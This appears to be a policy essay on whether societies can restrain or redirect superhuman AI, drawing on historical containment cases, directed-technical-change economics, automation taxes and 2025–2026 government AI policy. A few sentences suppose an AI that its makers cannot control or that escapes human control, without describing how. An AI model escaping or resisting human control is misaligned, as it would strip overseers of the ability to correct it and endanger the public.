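Barnett and colleagues begin their own list with Catholic monarchs, who tried to control printing through licences and censorship but failed to stop Protestantism. In January 1535 Francis I of France banned printing altogether, but he gave up within weeks. Most rulers wanted presses for their own decrees and prayer books, so they tried to control what people printed rather than ban printing. Printing could spread more slowly where demand was weaker. Muslim printers in the Ottoman Empire did not start publishing books in Turkish until the 1720s,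 nearly three centuries after Gutenberg, although historians disagree about how far the sultans were responsible for the delay.

Britain banned the export of textile machinery in stages during the eighteenth century and did not lift the ban until 1843. It also forbade skilled workers to emigrate. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English mill, left for America after memorizing the design of Richard Arkwright's spinning frame. By the end of 1790 he was spinning cotton in Rhode Island. Arkwright had patented the frame in 1769, so the ban gave Britain a lead of perhaps twenty years.

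The American government treated strong encryption as a munition, so nobody could export it without a licence. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program that soon spread abroad over the internet. The government investigated him for three years but never charged him. Meanwhile, a publisher printed the whole program as a book, because the rules did not cover books. The government also promoted the Clipper Chip, an encryption device to which officials would hold a spare key, but hardly anyone bought it. It lifted most of the export controls in 2000. Until then companies had sold foreigners weaker versions of their software, so this too was a delay, though a short one.

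All three of these technologies already existed and worked when governments tried to contain them. Britain wanted to keep its spinning frames, and the American government used strong encryption itself. Each government was trying to keep an advantage from others, who could see exactly what they were missing. These cases are more like trying to stop a finished AI model from spreading than deciding not to build one. They give us good reason to expect that restraint would be far harder once somebody had built superhuman AI.

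### Mechanize's rule against the record

The table compares the main cases. "Detection" means how easily outsiders could notice someone breaking the restriction.

| Technology | Size and speed of advantage | Substitutes | Detection | Who had to hold back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Large, but years away | Few | Hard | One small profession | Delay of 1–2 years |
| Human cloning, heritable editing | Small at first, takes decades | Fertility treatment, embryo screening | Hard before a birth | Many clinics and laboratories | Delay so far, with one known breach |
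| Mirror bacteria | Unclear, years away | Mirror molecules made by chemists | Hard | A few laboratories | Too early to tell |
| Nuclear power | Large, slow | Coal, gas, renewables | Easy | Each country separately | Partial, varies by country |
| CFCs | Moderate, already in use | Good ones by about 1990 | Easy | A few big producers, all states | Almost complete abandonment |
| Solar geoengineering | Very large and fast, but shared by all | Cutting emissions, slowly | Easy at full scale | Any large country | Delay so far |
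| Nuclear weapons | Decisive, within years | An ally's protection | Tests easy, early work hard | About three dozen states | Most states abstained, nine did not |
| Biological weapons | Uncertain | Other weapons | Hard | All states | Widely abandoned, with massive Soviet cheating |
| Printing press | Large, within years | Scribes, at far greater cost | Presses easy, books hard | Every ruler in Europe | Failure |
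| Textile machinery | Large, within years | Hand labour | Hard | Britain alone | Delay of about 20 years |
| Strong encryption | Large, immediate | Weaker encryption | Nearly impossible | The United States alone | Delay of several years |
| Superhuman AI | Possibly decisive, speed disputed | Specialist AI, current models | Large training runs fairly easy | A few developers, two main states | Undecided |

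No case in the table is a clear exception to Mechanize's rule. Whenever a technology gave its adopters a large, quick advantage, somebody adopted it. Geoengineering comes closest, but its benefits are shared. Tokugawa Japan gave up guns despite their obvious military advantage, but only while it had no armed rival nearby.

But the rule rests on very few cases. Nuclear weapons fit it best, followed by printing, machinery and encryption. If restraint on such technologies worked half the time, four failures in a row would still happen one time in sixteen, and these four cases aren't a random sample. They support the view that restraint is difficult when the advantage is decisive, but they can't show that it never works.

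Barnett and colleagues also apply the rule in two ways that need separate evidence. The first is that humanity as a whole can't forgo a decisive technology, which holds if even one adopter takes it up. The second is that any nation that declines AI "will quickly fall far behind". Nuclear weapons support the first claim but count against the second, since Japan, Germany and South Korea became rich and secure under American protection without their own. It is an open question whether a country could rely on an ally's AI in the same way.

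Whoever holds an overwhelming technological lead may gain less from it than they hope. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would be decisive. The United States had a lead of almost exactly four years, from 1945 to 1949, but did not use it to stop the Soviet Union from catching up.

### The cases nobody remembers

States have considered and abandoned some weapons that are less well known than the atomic bomb. Verfassungsblog's examples include a bomb proposed by the physicist Edward Teller, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, and radioactive dust, which America, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on as a weapon. In England, people avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

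If historians forget abandoned technologies more often than built ones, they could badly underestimate how often restraint works. Suppose people have seriously considered 100 risky but valuable technologies, built 60 and dropped 40. If historians remember all 60 that were built but only four of those that were dropped, they will know of 64 cases and conclude that restraint works about 6 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 40 per cent.

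People who compile lists of restraint have the opposite problem, because they are looking for examples. Maas has gathered about 160 candidates and says that many need much more analysis. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* separates the three cases its researchers have investigated from a longer list they have not, which includes airships and fracking. Some candidates were probably just bad ideas, such as the nuclear-powered aircraft on Maas's list, which were dangerous and expensive. Maas also attributes the decline of electric cars after the 1900s partly to drivers who thought petrol engines were more masculine, but the short range of the batteries seems at least as good an explanation.

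Secrecy is another source of error. The Biological Weapons Convention looked like a success to most outsiders for almost twenty years, so a list of restrained technologies drawn up in 1985 would have included biological weapons. Some restraint that looks solid today may also involve undetected cheating. The true rate of success is therefore very uncertain, and Maas concludes that people should be less pessimistic about restraint than the famous failures make them, but not optimistic.

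### Where AI falls

The advantage from AI looks closer in size to that from nuclear weapons than to that from cloning, and companies can keep much of the value, unlike with geoengineering. In 2023 AI Impacts pointed out that the sums at stake in its cases were far larger than the roughly $100 billion a year going into AI, but Anthropic's spending commitments alone are now several times that amount. Grace makes an important exception for AI that its makers can't control. If such AI would probably ruin whoever built it, it is like a useless machine that nobody bothers to make, and the only danger is that someone builds it by mistake. As with Aguirre's similar argument, this gives only the developers who believe it a reason to hold back.

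Substitutes for superhuman AI are better than Mechanize's founders acknowledge, at least for now. But if a rival had superhuman AI, the specialist systems and existing models that Lovely would keep would be a poor replacement.

The largest AI training runs are easier to detect than work in a biology laboratory, because they need huge data centres. But AI Impacts warns that a data centre training a new AI may be hard to tell from one updating a search engine, whereas a half-built reactor is unmistakable.

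Few actors are involved, as with CFCs, but their number may grow. Zelikow, the historian who thinks the bomb depended on one country's decision, told the Hoover Institution that knowledge about frontier AI is spreading very fast and that America shouldn't count on a lead nobody can close. He evidently doesn't expect AI to depend on one country's decision too.

In a 2022 Verfassungsblog article, Maas names three conditions that helped societies hold back technologies in the past: development was slow and its payoff uncertain, with nothing to sell along the way; a single institution was in charge; and the public disliked the technology. Maas thought that none of these applied to AI to the same degree. The first two apply even less today, since every new model brings in revenue and several companies are competing to build the next one, but public dislike of AI has grown a great deal.

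Restraint may also have to work better for AI than it has for any other technology. For someone who opposes nuclear power because of the waste, one reactor is half as bad as two, so a policy that stops most reactors achieves most of its aim. But AI Impacts points out that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. By that standard, persuading some two dozen countries to give up nuclear weapons while nine kept them would count as a failure. Delaying AI is less demanding than preventing it permanently, because the delay only has to last until developers can show that the system is safe. Most of the restraint in the table amounted to delay.

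## Can governments redirect commercial incentives?

Mechanize's founders think a society can give up a technology only if a substitute works about as well for nearly the same price. Their rule takes the supply of substitutes as given. But companies decide what to invent based on what they expect will sell, and governments influence what sells through taxes, subsidies and their own purchases. If governments can make a substitute worth inventing, they have more control over technology than the rule implies.

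The economist John Hicks suggested in 1932 that when something becomes expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Richard Newell, Adam Jaffe and Robert Stavins found an example in air conditioners. While American energy prices were stable, manufacturers mainly made the machines cheaper to buy, but after the oil price rises of the 1970s they made them more efficient.

### Prices and market size

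Hicks's idea grew into the theory of directed technical change, which holds that prices, market size and policy determine which kinds of invention people pursue. Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, identified two forces behind the choice. The price effect favours inventions that help make expensive goods, usually those that require scarce inputs. The market size effect favours inventions that many people can use.

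Acemoglu (2016), in *14.452 Economic Growth*, his lecture notes at MIT, puts the two forces into one condition. Suppose an inventor can design a machine for skilled workers or one for unskilled workers. The relative value of the two inventions is

Vₕ / Vₗ = (pₕ / pₗ)^(1/β) × (H / L)

Vₕ is the value today of the future profits from a new machine for skilled workers, and Vₗ is the same for unskilled workers. pₕ and pₗ are the prices of the goods each group makes. H and L are the numbers of skilled and unskilled workers, and β is the share of the income from these goods that goes to workers. If both machines are equally easy to invent, inventors will work on the one with the higher value.

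When the number of skilled workers doubles relative to unskilled workers, the relative market for the machines they use doubles too, but the goods they make become more plentiful and therefore cheaper. If β is two thirds and the relative price of those goods falls by 20 per cent, the ratio changes by a factor of 2 × 0.8^1.5, or 1.43, and inventors have more reason to design for skilled workers. If buyers have little use for the extra goods and the relative price halves, the factor is 2 × 0.5^1.5, or 0.71, and inventors have less reason to design for them. The result depends on how readily buyers substitute one good for the other.

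Acemoglu uses the theory to explain why technology has favoured different workers at different times. In the early nineteenth century, factories with plenty of unskilled labour used interchangeable parts to replace artisans who worked with chisel and file. The supply of American college graduates has grown for decades, yet the extra pay they earn over other workers has risen since the late 1970s. He argues that having more graduates made it more profitable to invent technology for them to use.

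Market size also explains much of the enthusiasm for automation. When Mechanize launched in April 2025, its founders pointed out that the world's workers earn more than $60 trillion a year, all of which is a potential market for a machine that can do any job. But the size of that market depends on the law. A tax on the profits from such a machine would reduce its value to an inventor, as would a ban on using it in courtrooms or hospitals.

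### When a temporary policy is enough

*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) applied the theory to climate change. In its model, companies can use "dirty" machines, which pollute, or "clean" ones. Scientists choose which kind to improve based on prices and market size, as before, but also on how likely their research is to succeed and how good the existing machines are. The quality of existing machines matters because inventors build on earlier work, so a technology that starts ahead attracts more research and gets further ahead.

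Dirty machines start out more advanced, so without a policy every scientist works on them until pollution causes a disaster. A large enough subsidy for clean research makes the scientists switch. Clean machines then improve while dirty ones stay the same. Once the clean ones have caught up, scientists can earn more by continuing to work on them, so they will keep doing so after the government ends the subsidy.

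This works only if clean and dirty energy are close substitutes. If they are poor substitutes, growth in clean industries also increases demand for dirty energy, so the government has to keep intervening. If the economy needs both kinds in fairly fixed proportions, the only way to avoid disaster is to stop growing.

A temporary subsidy may still have to last for decades. Acemoglu and colleagues simulate two cases, which differ in how easily clean and dirty inputs can replace each other. In the case where this is harder, if dirty machines start out twice as good as clean ones, their formulas imply that the subsidy must at first add about 160 per cent to the profits from clean research, and that the government must keep some subsidy for about 40 years. If dirty machines start out four times as good, the figures are about 555 per cent and 75 years. The periods are so long partly because the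 simulated machines improve by only 2 per cent a year. If they improved by 20 per cent a year, the clean ones could make up a twofold gap in about four years.

For the same reason, a ten-year delay does as much harm in one of their simulations as a permanent 8.5 per cent cut in consumption. They also find that a government should combine a carbon tax with research subsidies. Without the subsidies, the tax would in one case have to start 40 times as high, because it would have to redirect research as well as reduce current pollution.

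### What happened when energy prices rose

The oil crises of the 1970s gave economists a chance to test the theory. In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, Popp (2002) studied American patents from 1970 to 1994 in 11 technologies for supplying or saving energy. He measured each technology's share of all patent applications, so that a general rise or fall in patenting would not distort the result. He also used citations between patents to estimate how much useful knowledge was already available to inventors.

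Popp found that a 10 per cent rise in energy prices eventually increased energy patenting by about 3.5 per cent. By the same estimate, doubling prices would increase it by about 28 per cent. More than half the effect came within five years (Popp 2003, *Lessons From Patents*). Some fields responded much more strongly than average. Americans applied for 10 solar energy patents in 1972, 36 in 1973, 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975.

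Patenting in most of these technologies peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp attributes the early peak to diminishing returns, because inventors had already made the easier discoveries. Even so, he estimated in another study that inventions prompted by higher prices accounted for about a third of the change in energy use that followed.

OPEC and war drove up the price of oil in the 1970s, so Popp's evidence concerns prices more than policy. Fuel taxes provide a more direct test. In *Carbon taxes, path dependency and directed technical change* (2016), Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues tracked the patents of individual car-industry companies across 80 countries over several decades. They counted patents for internal combustion engines as dirty and patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean. Companies facing higher fuel prices, including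 tax, shifted from dirty inventions towards clean ones. ITIF's *What do we know about environmental innovation* (2019) puts the effect of 10 per cent higher fuel prices at 10 per cent more clean innovation and 6 per cent less dirty innovation.

Aghion and colleagues also found the path dependence that the theory predicts. A company with many clean patents was more likely to produce further clean inventions, and so was a company surrounded by others working on clean technology. Path dependence makes policy harder at first, because most carmakers have a long history with petrol engines, but it also makes a successful policy easier to maintain over time.

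In 2005 the European Union opened a carbon market that requires power stations and large factories to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Because the market covers only plants above a certain size, Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre could compare companies that owned a covered plant with similar companies whose plants were too small, before and after it opened. The market increased low-carbon patenting among the covered companies by as much as 10 per cent, without reducing their other patents. But these companies produce only a small part of Europe's low-carbon inventions, so the total rose by only about 1 per cent. Permits were also cheap for much of the period, and the price fell close to zero in 2007.

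Together these studies are strong evidence that governments can change what companies invent. *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (2022), a review of the research, also concludes that fuel and energy prices affect what companies invent. In *Green Innovation*, Hémous (2024) argues that choices about technology largely explain why otherwise similar countries emit such different amounts of carbon dioxide per person. But most of the measured effects are moderate, and new patents don't necessarily change what companies sell. Many patents have little commercial value, and a company can develop a cleaner engine while selling mostly the old one.

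The design of a policy also affects what people invent. Before 1990, most new coal plants in the United States had to install scrubbers that removed 90 per cent of the sulphur dioxide from their smoke. Inventors made the scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at removing sulphur, because nobody gained from exceeding 90 per cent. The Clean Air Act of 1990 introduced tradable permits, which rewarded any reduction. Popp found fewer scrubber patents after that, but the new inventions improved removal, and in 1995 power companies installed 11 scrubbers that removed at least 95 per cent.

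### Solar power and coal

Drago considers renewable energy one of the best examples of people steering technology, and argues that Mechanize's founders overlook it in their discussion of energy. He points out that fossil fuels long had no good substitute, until governments and investors funded one before it could compete.

The history of solar power mostly supports the view that governments can redirect commercial incentives. Satellites were among the first important uses for solar cells, which were far too expensive for ordinary use. The research boom of the 1970s faded as oil got cheaper, but Japan began subsidising rooftop panels in the 1990s. In 2000 Germany guaranteed owners of new panels about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, several times the market price. The guarantee created a large market, and Chinese manufacturers built enormous factories to supply it.

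Solar panels cost more than $100 per watt in the mid-1970s and less than 40 cents by 2019, after adjusting for inflation. Panel costs fell by about 97 per cent between 1980 and 2012, and Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik attributed roughly 60 per cent of that decline to policies that expanded the market, and much of the rest to research that governments helped to fund. This is better evidence for Drago than the patent counts, because people in many countries now buy solar panels without a subsidy.

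Coal's decline has been much less complete. Britain got about 40 per cent of its electricity from coal in 2012 and closed its last coal power station in September 2024. A minimum carbon price, introduced in 2013, made coal more expensive to burn than gas. In the United States, cheap gas from fracking did more than climate policy to displace coal. But worldwide, people burned a record amount of coal in 2024. Renewables produced about a third of all electricity in 2025, not close to half, as Drago writes.

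Solar power therefore shows that governments can create a cheap substitute for a valuable technology, but also that the old technology can remain in use for decades afterwards. Doing the same with AI would require assistive AI to become cheaper than full automation. Electricity from a solar panel is the same as electricity from coal, so buyers switch as soon as it costs less. Mechanize's founders argue that assistive AI can't undercut full automation, because the people it assists still need wages. If they are right, a subsidy for assistive AI would have to be permanent in jobs where customers care only about the result. It could be temporary in jobs such as teaching young children, where many people would pay for a person anyway.

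### How taxes treat workers and machines

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that technologists, companies and policymakers all have too strong an incentive to build AI that imitates people. Such AI can do what workers do, so it weakens their bargaining power. Those who control it gain wealth and political influence, and the trap is that workers may then be unable to change the arrangement. He also thinks imitation is unambitious, because automating every job in ancient Greece would have given people plenty of pots and tunics but no modern medicine.

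Siddarth and colleagues cite a study by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that separates "displacement", in which machines take over tasks, from "reinstatement", in which technology creates new tasks for people. In the United States the two were roughly in balance from 1947 to 1987, and workers' share of national income was steady. Since then displacement has been faster and reinstatement slower. Siddarth and colleagues attribute this change partly to weaker regulation and the growing power of large companies, not to technology alone.

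Taxes may have encouraged automation. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the US taxes labour at an effective rate of between 25.5 and 33.5 per cent. The rate on equipment and software was about 10 per cent in the 2010s and fell to about 5 per cent after the 2017 tax reform, largely because companies could deduct the full cost of a machine immediately.

This can change a company's decision. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a worker will do a job for $75,000 a year after tax. At a tax rate of 25 per cent, the employer has to pay $100,000. A machine that does the same job costs $90,000 a year before tax, or about $94,700 with a 5 per cent tax. The company buys the machine, although without taxes it would cost $15,000 more than the worker. If the government taxed both at 25 per cent, the machine would cost $120,000 and the company would hire the worker.

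Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo calculated that the best mix of taxes on labour and capital would raise American employment by about 4 per cent. Many economists would object that low taxes on investment encourage companies to buy equipment that makes workers more productive, which raises wages. This objection is stronger for tools than for machines that replace people, but the tax code treats both the same. In July 2025 Congress made the immediate deduction for most equipment permanent, so the American tax system still favours machines.

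### How large a tax would have to be

Taxing workers and machines equally would remove a distortion, but it wouldn't make companies choose to assist workers if automation were far more profitable. Suppose a company can earn 120 by automating a job or 100 by assisting the person who does it. A tax of about 16.7 per cent on the profits from automation would reduce the 120 to 100, so the tax has to be higher than that for the company to prefer assistance. If automation earns 1,000 and assistance still earns 100, the tax has to exceed 90 per cent.

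| Profit from automating | Profit from assisting | Tax on automation needed to reverse the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 105 | 100 | 4.8% |
| 120 | 100 | 16.7% |
| 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 90% |

The objection from Mechanize's founders is therefore weak for the first two rows and very strong for the last. Governments already tax many things at 5 or 17 per cent, but a 90 per cent tax would give companies a very strong incentive to lobby against it, hide their automation or leave the country. A subsidy has the same problem, since it would have to raise the profits from assistance by 20 per cent in the second row and 900 per cent in the last.

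The gap between the two options can also change. If the profit from automation starts at 120 and grows by 50 per cent a year while assistance stays at 100, even a 50 per cent tax stops working in the second year. If assistance improves as quickly as automation, a tax of just over 16.7 per cent is enough indefinitely. Research subsidies could matter more in the long run than the tax, because they affect how quickly assistance improves. The same reasoning supports Drago's advice to build assistive tools now.

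A larger gap also weakens the economic case for steering. Suppose automating the job costs displaced workers 40. If the company gains only 20, society loses, and no tax on that gain could fully compensate the workers. If the company gains 900, the government could tax a small part of the gain to compensate the workers and leave everyone better off. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz reach a similar conclusion in *Steering Technological Progress*, finding that steering is most useful where governments are bad at redistributing income. As machines reduce the value of labour, the benefits of steering grow at first, but beyond some point redistribution becomes the better policy.

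Brynjolfsson's trap is a reason to be cautious about relying on redistribution, since people whose work nobody needs may lack the power to demand their share. Money also can't compensate anyone if superhuman AI escapes human control. A legal limit would address that risk better than a tax, because a limit can apply however profitable the technology is. But the penalty for breaking the limit still has to deter companies. If the authorities catch half of all violations, the fine must be more than 40 to deter a company that would gain 20, and more than 1,800 to deter one that would gain 900.

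Taxes on automation mainly influence the form that AI takes. They wouldn't necessarily affect whether anyone builds superhuman AI, because a developer could sell such a system as an assistant. A tax on the computing power used in training would be more relevant to that question, but it might have to be very high to stop a project. If a training run costs $1 billion and the developer expects it to bring in $10 billion, the tax would have to exceed 900 per cent of the cost to make the run unprofitable. A smaller tax would still discourage projects with poorer prospects and encourage developers to use less computing power.

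### Telling assistance from replacement

A government that taxes the replacement of workers by AI has to be able to recognise it, but the same AI model can help a lawyer write a contract or write one without a lawyer. The developer may not know whether a tool will replace workers, because that can depend on the customer. If a tool lets one radiologist do the work of two, a hospital can use the extra capacity to examine more patients or employ fewer radiologists.

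Cash machines are a well-known example. A tax official in 1990 would reasonably have classified them as a replacement for tellers. The economist James Bessen found that the average number of tellers in an American city branch fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. But branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the total number of tellers did not fall. Teller jobs declined later, as customers began to bank on their phones.

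Companies would also adapt to whatever definition a government chose. If a law exempted any system with a person in charge, a company could employ someone to approve the system's decisions without reviewing them. The old sulphur rules similarly rewarded cheaper compliance instead of cleaner smoke. If governments instead taxed companies based on how few employees they have, they would not have to judge each machine. However, the tax would penalise industries that have always needed a lot of equipment, and a company could avoid some of it by moving work to contractors.

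The simplest solution is to tax labour less, which requires no definition of automation. This would be expensive, because income and payroll taxes provide more than four fifths of the US government's revenue, and most of that comes from wages. South Korea planned a more modest change in 2017, reducing its tax deduction for investment in automation by up to two percentage points. Newspapers called this the world's first robot tax, although it only made an existing subsidy smaller.

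### If companies move abroad

A company may move to another country to avoid a tax. In the example where automation pays 120 and assistance pays 100, a company would leave a country with a high automation tax if moving cost less than 20. If automation paid 1,000, the company would leave unless moving cost more than 900. *Silicon Sovereigns* observes that governments outside the European Union have already hesitated to pass AI laws, partly because the laws might drive innovation elsewhere.

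A government can give AI developers less reason to move abroad by taxing the use of AI instead of its development. A developer can move its laboratory to Singapore, but it can't take American hospitals and law firms with it. The United States and Europe have many of the richest customers, which gives them considerable influence over companies based elsewhere. Imported goods are a harder case, because a fully automated factory abroad can export to a country that taxes automation. The European Union began charging for the carbon in certain imports in January 2026. A similar charge for automation would be harder to calculate, because officials can estimate the carbon in a tonne of steel fairly well but would find it much harder to estimate how many jobs a foreign company has automated.

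Policy in one group of countries may also help the rest of the world change. In an earlier version of their study, Acemoglu and colleagues added a second group of countries to their economic model and found that rules in the richer countries alone might prevent an environmental disaster if clean and dirty energy were close enough substitutes. Global coordination was still the best policy. Solar power fits this pattern fairly well. German customers subsidized early panels by paying high prices, and countries without such subsidies later bought cheap ones. Assistive AI could spread the same way, but only if it became good enough for companies to choose it where automation is untaxed.

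### Proposals for AI and taxes

Several recent proposals use these tools, but not all for the same purpose. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested a "token tax" that might take about 3 per cent of AI companies' revenue and redistribute it. The tax would probably be too small to change what companies build. That is acceptable if the purpose is to raise money, because a tax that stopped automation would collect no revenue from it.

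In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a robot tax on large companies, along with a 32-hour working week at the same pay. The tax could discourage companies from replacing workers and fund compensation for those they do replace, but the more it discourages replacement, the less money it raises. Officials would also have to decide when a machine has replaced someone. A shorter week at the same pay might even encourage automation, because it would make each hour of work more expensive.

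In 2023, Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson proposed a plan aimed more directly at changing what people invent. It would tax labour and equipment more equally, fund research on AI that complements workers and give the government more expertise in judging such systems. *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, which they published in 2026, emphasises technologies that create new tasks for people. Their plan fits the evidence from energy better than a tax alone would, since Acemoglu's climate research found that combining a tax with subsidies costs less than using only a tax.

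Public services are a promising place to try this. Governments pay for much of the world's education and health care, so they can choose what to buy without first defining automation for the whole economy. A health service could offer to buy diagnostic tools that let nurses treat conditions they now refer to doctors, and pay according to patients' results. Developers would have a guaranteed market for assistive AI before it could compete with automation elsewhere. Germany's guaranteed price similarly gave solar manufacturers a market while panels were still expensive.

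## Do governments want to slow or redirect AI?

Garrison Lovely thinks governments have reasons to tax automation or buy assistive tools. Governments "are not profit maximizers," he wrote in The Guardian. They want economic growth, but he thinks they also care about employment, social stability, market concentration and, "occasionally, democracy". He doubts they are ready for a world where technology has put most people out of work.

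Lovely is right that governments have motives other than profit, but that doesn't mean they want less AI or a different kind. A government that is indifferent to profit can still want the most capable AI as soon as possible, to arm itself or to create an economic boom that helps it win the next election. It can also deal with most of his worries afterwards, by paying the unemployed or fining a monopolist. Governments' actions in 2025 and 2026 are better evidence of what they want.

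### Employment

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 71 per cent of Americans expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024, and that only 5 per cent expect more. Among adults under 30, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 61 to 73 per cent.

Economists had measured much smaller losses by 2025. In August of that year, Erik Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues reported from American payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent since late 2022, relative to less exposed work. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard followed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and ruled out average effects on pay or hours above 1 per cent. Both findings could be correct, since beginners are a small part of the workforce and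 an employer can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. But both studies predate the AI agents that now finish long tasks alone, so they may understate the current effects.

American politicians have mostly responded by asking for information. In November 2025, Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley proposed requiring large companies to report how many people they lay off because of AI. New York State already asks employers who file notice of mass layoffs whether automation was a reason. Neither measure makes replacing workers more expensive. California's legislature tried to stop employers from relying on software alone to discipline or dismiss people, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. Illinois banned AI therapists in August 2025, but mainly to protect patients.

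Chinese authorities have done more for individual workers. In December 2025 Beijing's labour bureau publicised the case of a man named Liu, who collected map data by hand until his employer switched to AI and dismissed him. The company called the switch a "major change in objective circumstances", which can justify a dismissal under Chinese law. The arbitrators disagreed, reasoning that the company had chosen to adopt AI and couldn't pass the risk on to its employee. A court in Hangzhou later ruled for another worker on similar grounds. These decisions make it more expensive to replace someone already on the payroll, but they don't affect a company that automates a job before hiring anyone for it. China's central government also wants more automation, and its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and similar applications by 2027.

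The European Union's AI Act classes software used to hire, promote or dismiss people as high-risk, so developers must test it and employers must have a person oversee it. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, because the technical standards weren't ready and companies complained about the burden. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on a postponement. The EU has kept these protections for workers in the law but delayed them, putting competitiveness first for now.

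### Stability

Fear of catastrophe led to the two best-known American state laws on advanced AI. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. All of them must report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and the largest must also publish how they assess catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours.

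Neither law caps how capable a model can be. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and Anthropic took in about that much every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Both laws are milder than what legislators first passed. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. At the federal level, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) mentions an accord between the major AI companies and the White House that calls for internal and external reviews, but the accord is voluntary.

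China controls AI more strictly before release. Before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company has to register it with the authorities and test, among other things, whether its answers stay within political limits. Since September 2025, online services have also had to label AI-generated content. Complying takes developers time and money. But the rules protect the Communist Party's control of public opinion and don't limit a model's abilities.

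American towns have imposed the most direct physical limits, for reasons that have little to do with superhuman AI. In a March 2026 poll described in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026), 65 per cent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. In November voters passed more than 40 local measures against data centres. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) reports that the measures ranged from zoning rules to outright bans and that 21 were in Ohio. Cato, a libertarian think tank, fears that companies will build elsewhere, and notes that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia. Building elsewhere would move the computing power without reducing it, although finding new sites takes time.

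The Senate has taken up the same complaint. On November 9 it voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But the bill would also change federal permitting, and neighbours may more readily accept a data centre that pays for its own power. Financial regulators have been more cautious still. In November the Bank of England warned about AI debt but did not impose a rule.

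### Concentration

Courts and competition authorities have acted against particular companies. In September 2025 an American judge who had found that Google illegally monopolised online search barred it from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini app. The judge let Google keep the Chrome browser. That December the European Commission began investigating whether Meta was shutting rival AI assistants out of WhatsApp.

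Such cases could easily speed up AI development. If rival assistants can reach WhatsApp's users, more companies have a reason to build them, and each additional independent team makes an early breakthrough more likely. Attempts to spread access could have the same effect. For example, SB 53 set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and others who can't afford their own.

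Owning shares in AI companies might weaken a government's independence from the industry. The Cato Institute mentions calls in the summer of 2026 for the American government to invest in leading AI companies. The public would get part of the gains, but the government would also acquire the profit motive that Lovely says governments lack.

### Growth, revenue and China

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was titled *Winning the Race*. It listed more than 90 measures, most of them meant to remove rules, build data centres and sell American AI abroad. It also acknowledged concerns about jobs, but proposed to study AI's effects on employment and retrain workers rather than slow the technology.

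Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, and Birnbaum calls AI an engine of American economic growth. A president who slowed that spending would risk a recession before voters saw any benefit.

Tax revenue is a weaker reason for speed than the industry suggests. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption, and that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. Even if the estimate is right, that revenue comes to about $56 billion a year. Income and payroll taxes bring in about $4.4 trillion a year, so the gain would disappear if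 AI replaced enough workers to cut those receipts by 1.3 per cent.

Trump opposes a slowdown because of rivalry with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). But since 2022 the same rivalry has also led the United States to limit which AI chips Nvidia, one of its most valuable companies, can sell to China. These controls have cost billions of dollars in sales. They are the clearest case of a government acting against commercial interest in AI, although their purpose is to slow China and keep America ahead.

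Commercial interest has pushed back there too. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the revenue. Congress may now tighten export controls. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan push to do so in the year-end defence bill, after a scandal over Nvidia's links with a Singapore company that allegedly helped supply restricted chips to China.

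### Washington against the states

Congress has passed no general AI law, so the industry has mainly tried to stop states from passing their own. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to reject a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. That December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and withholding some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

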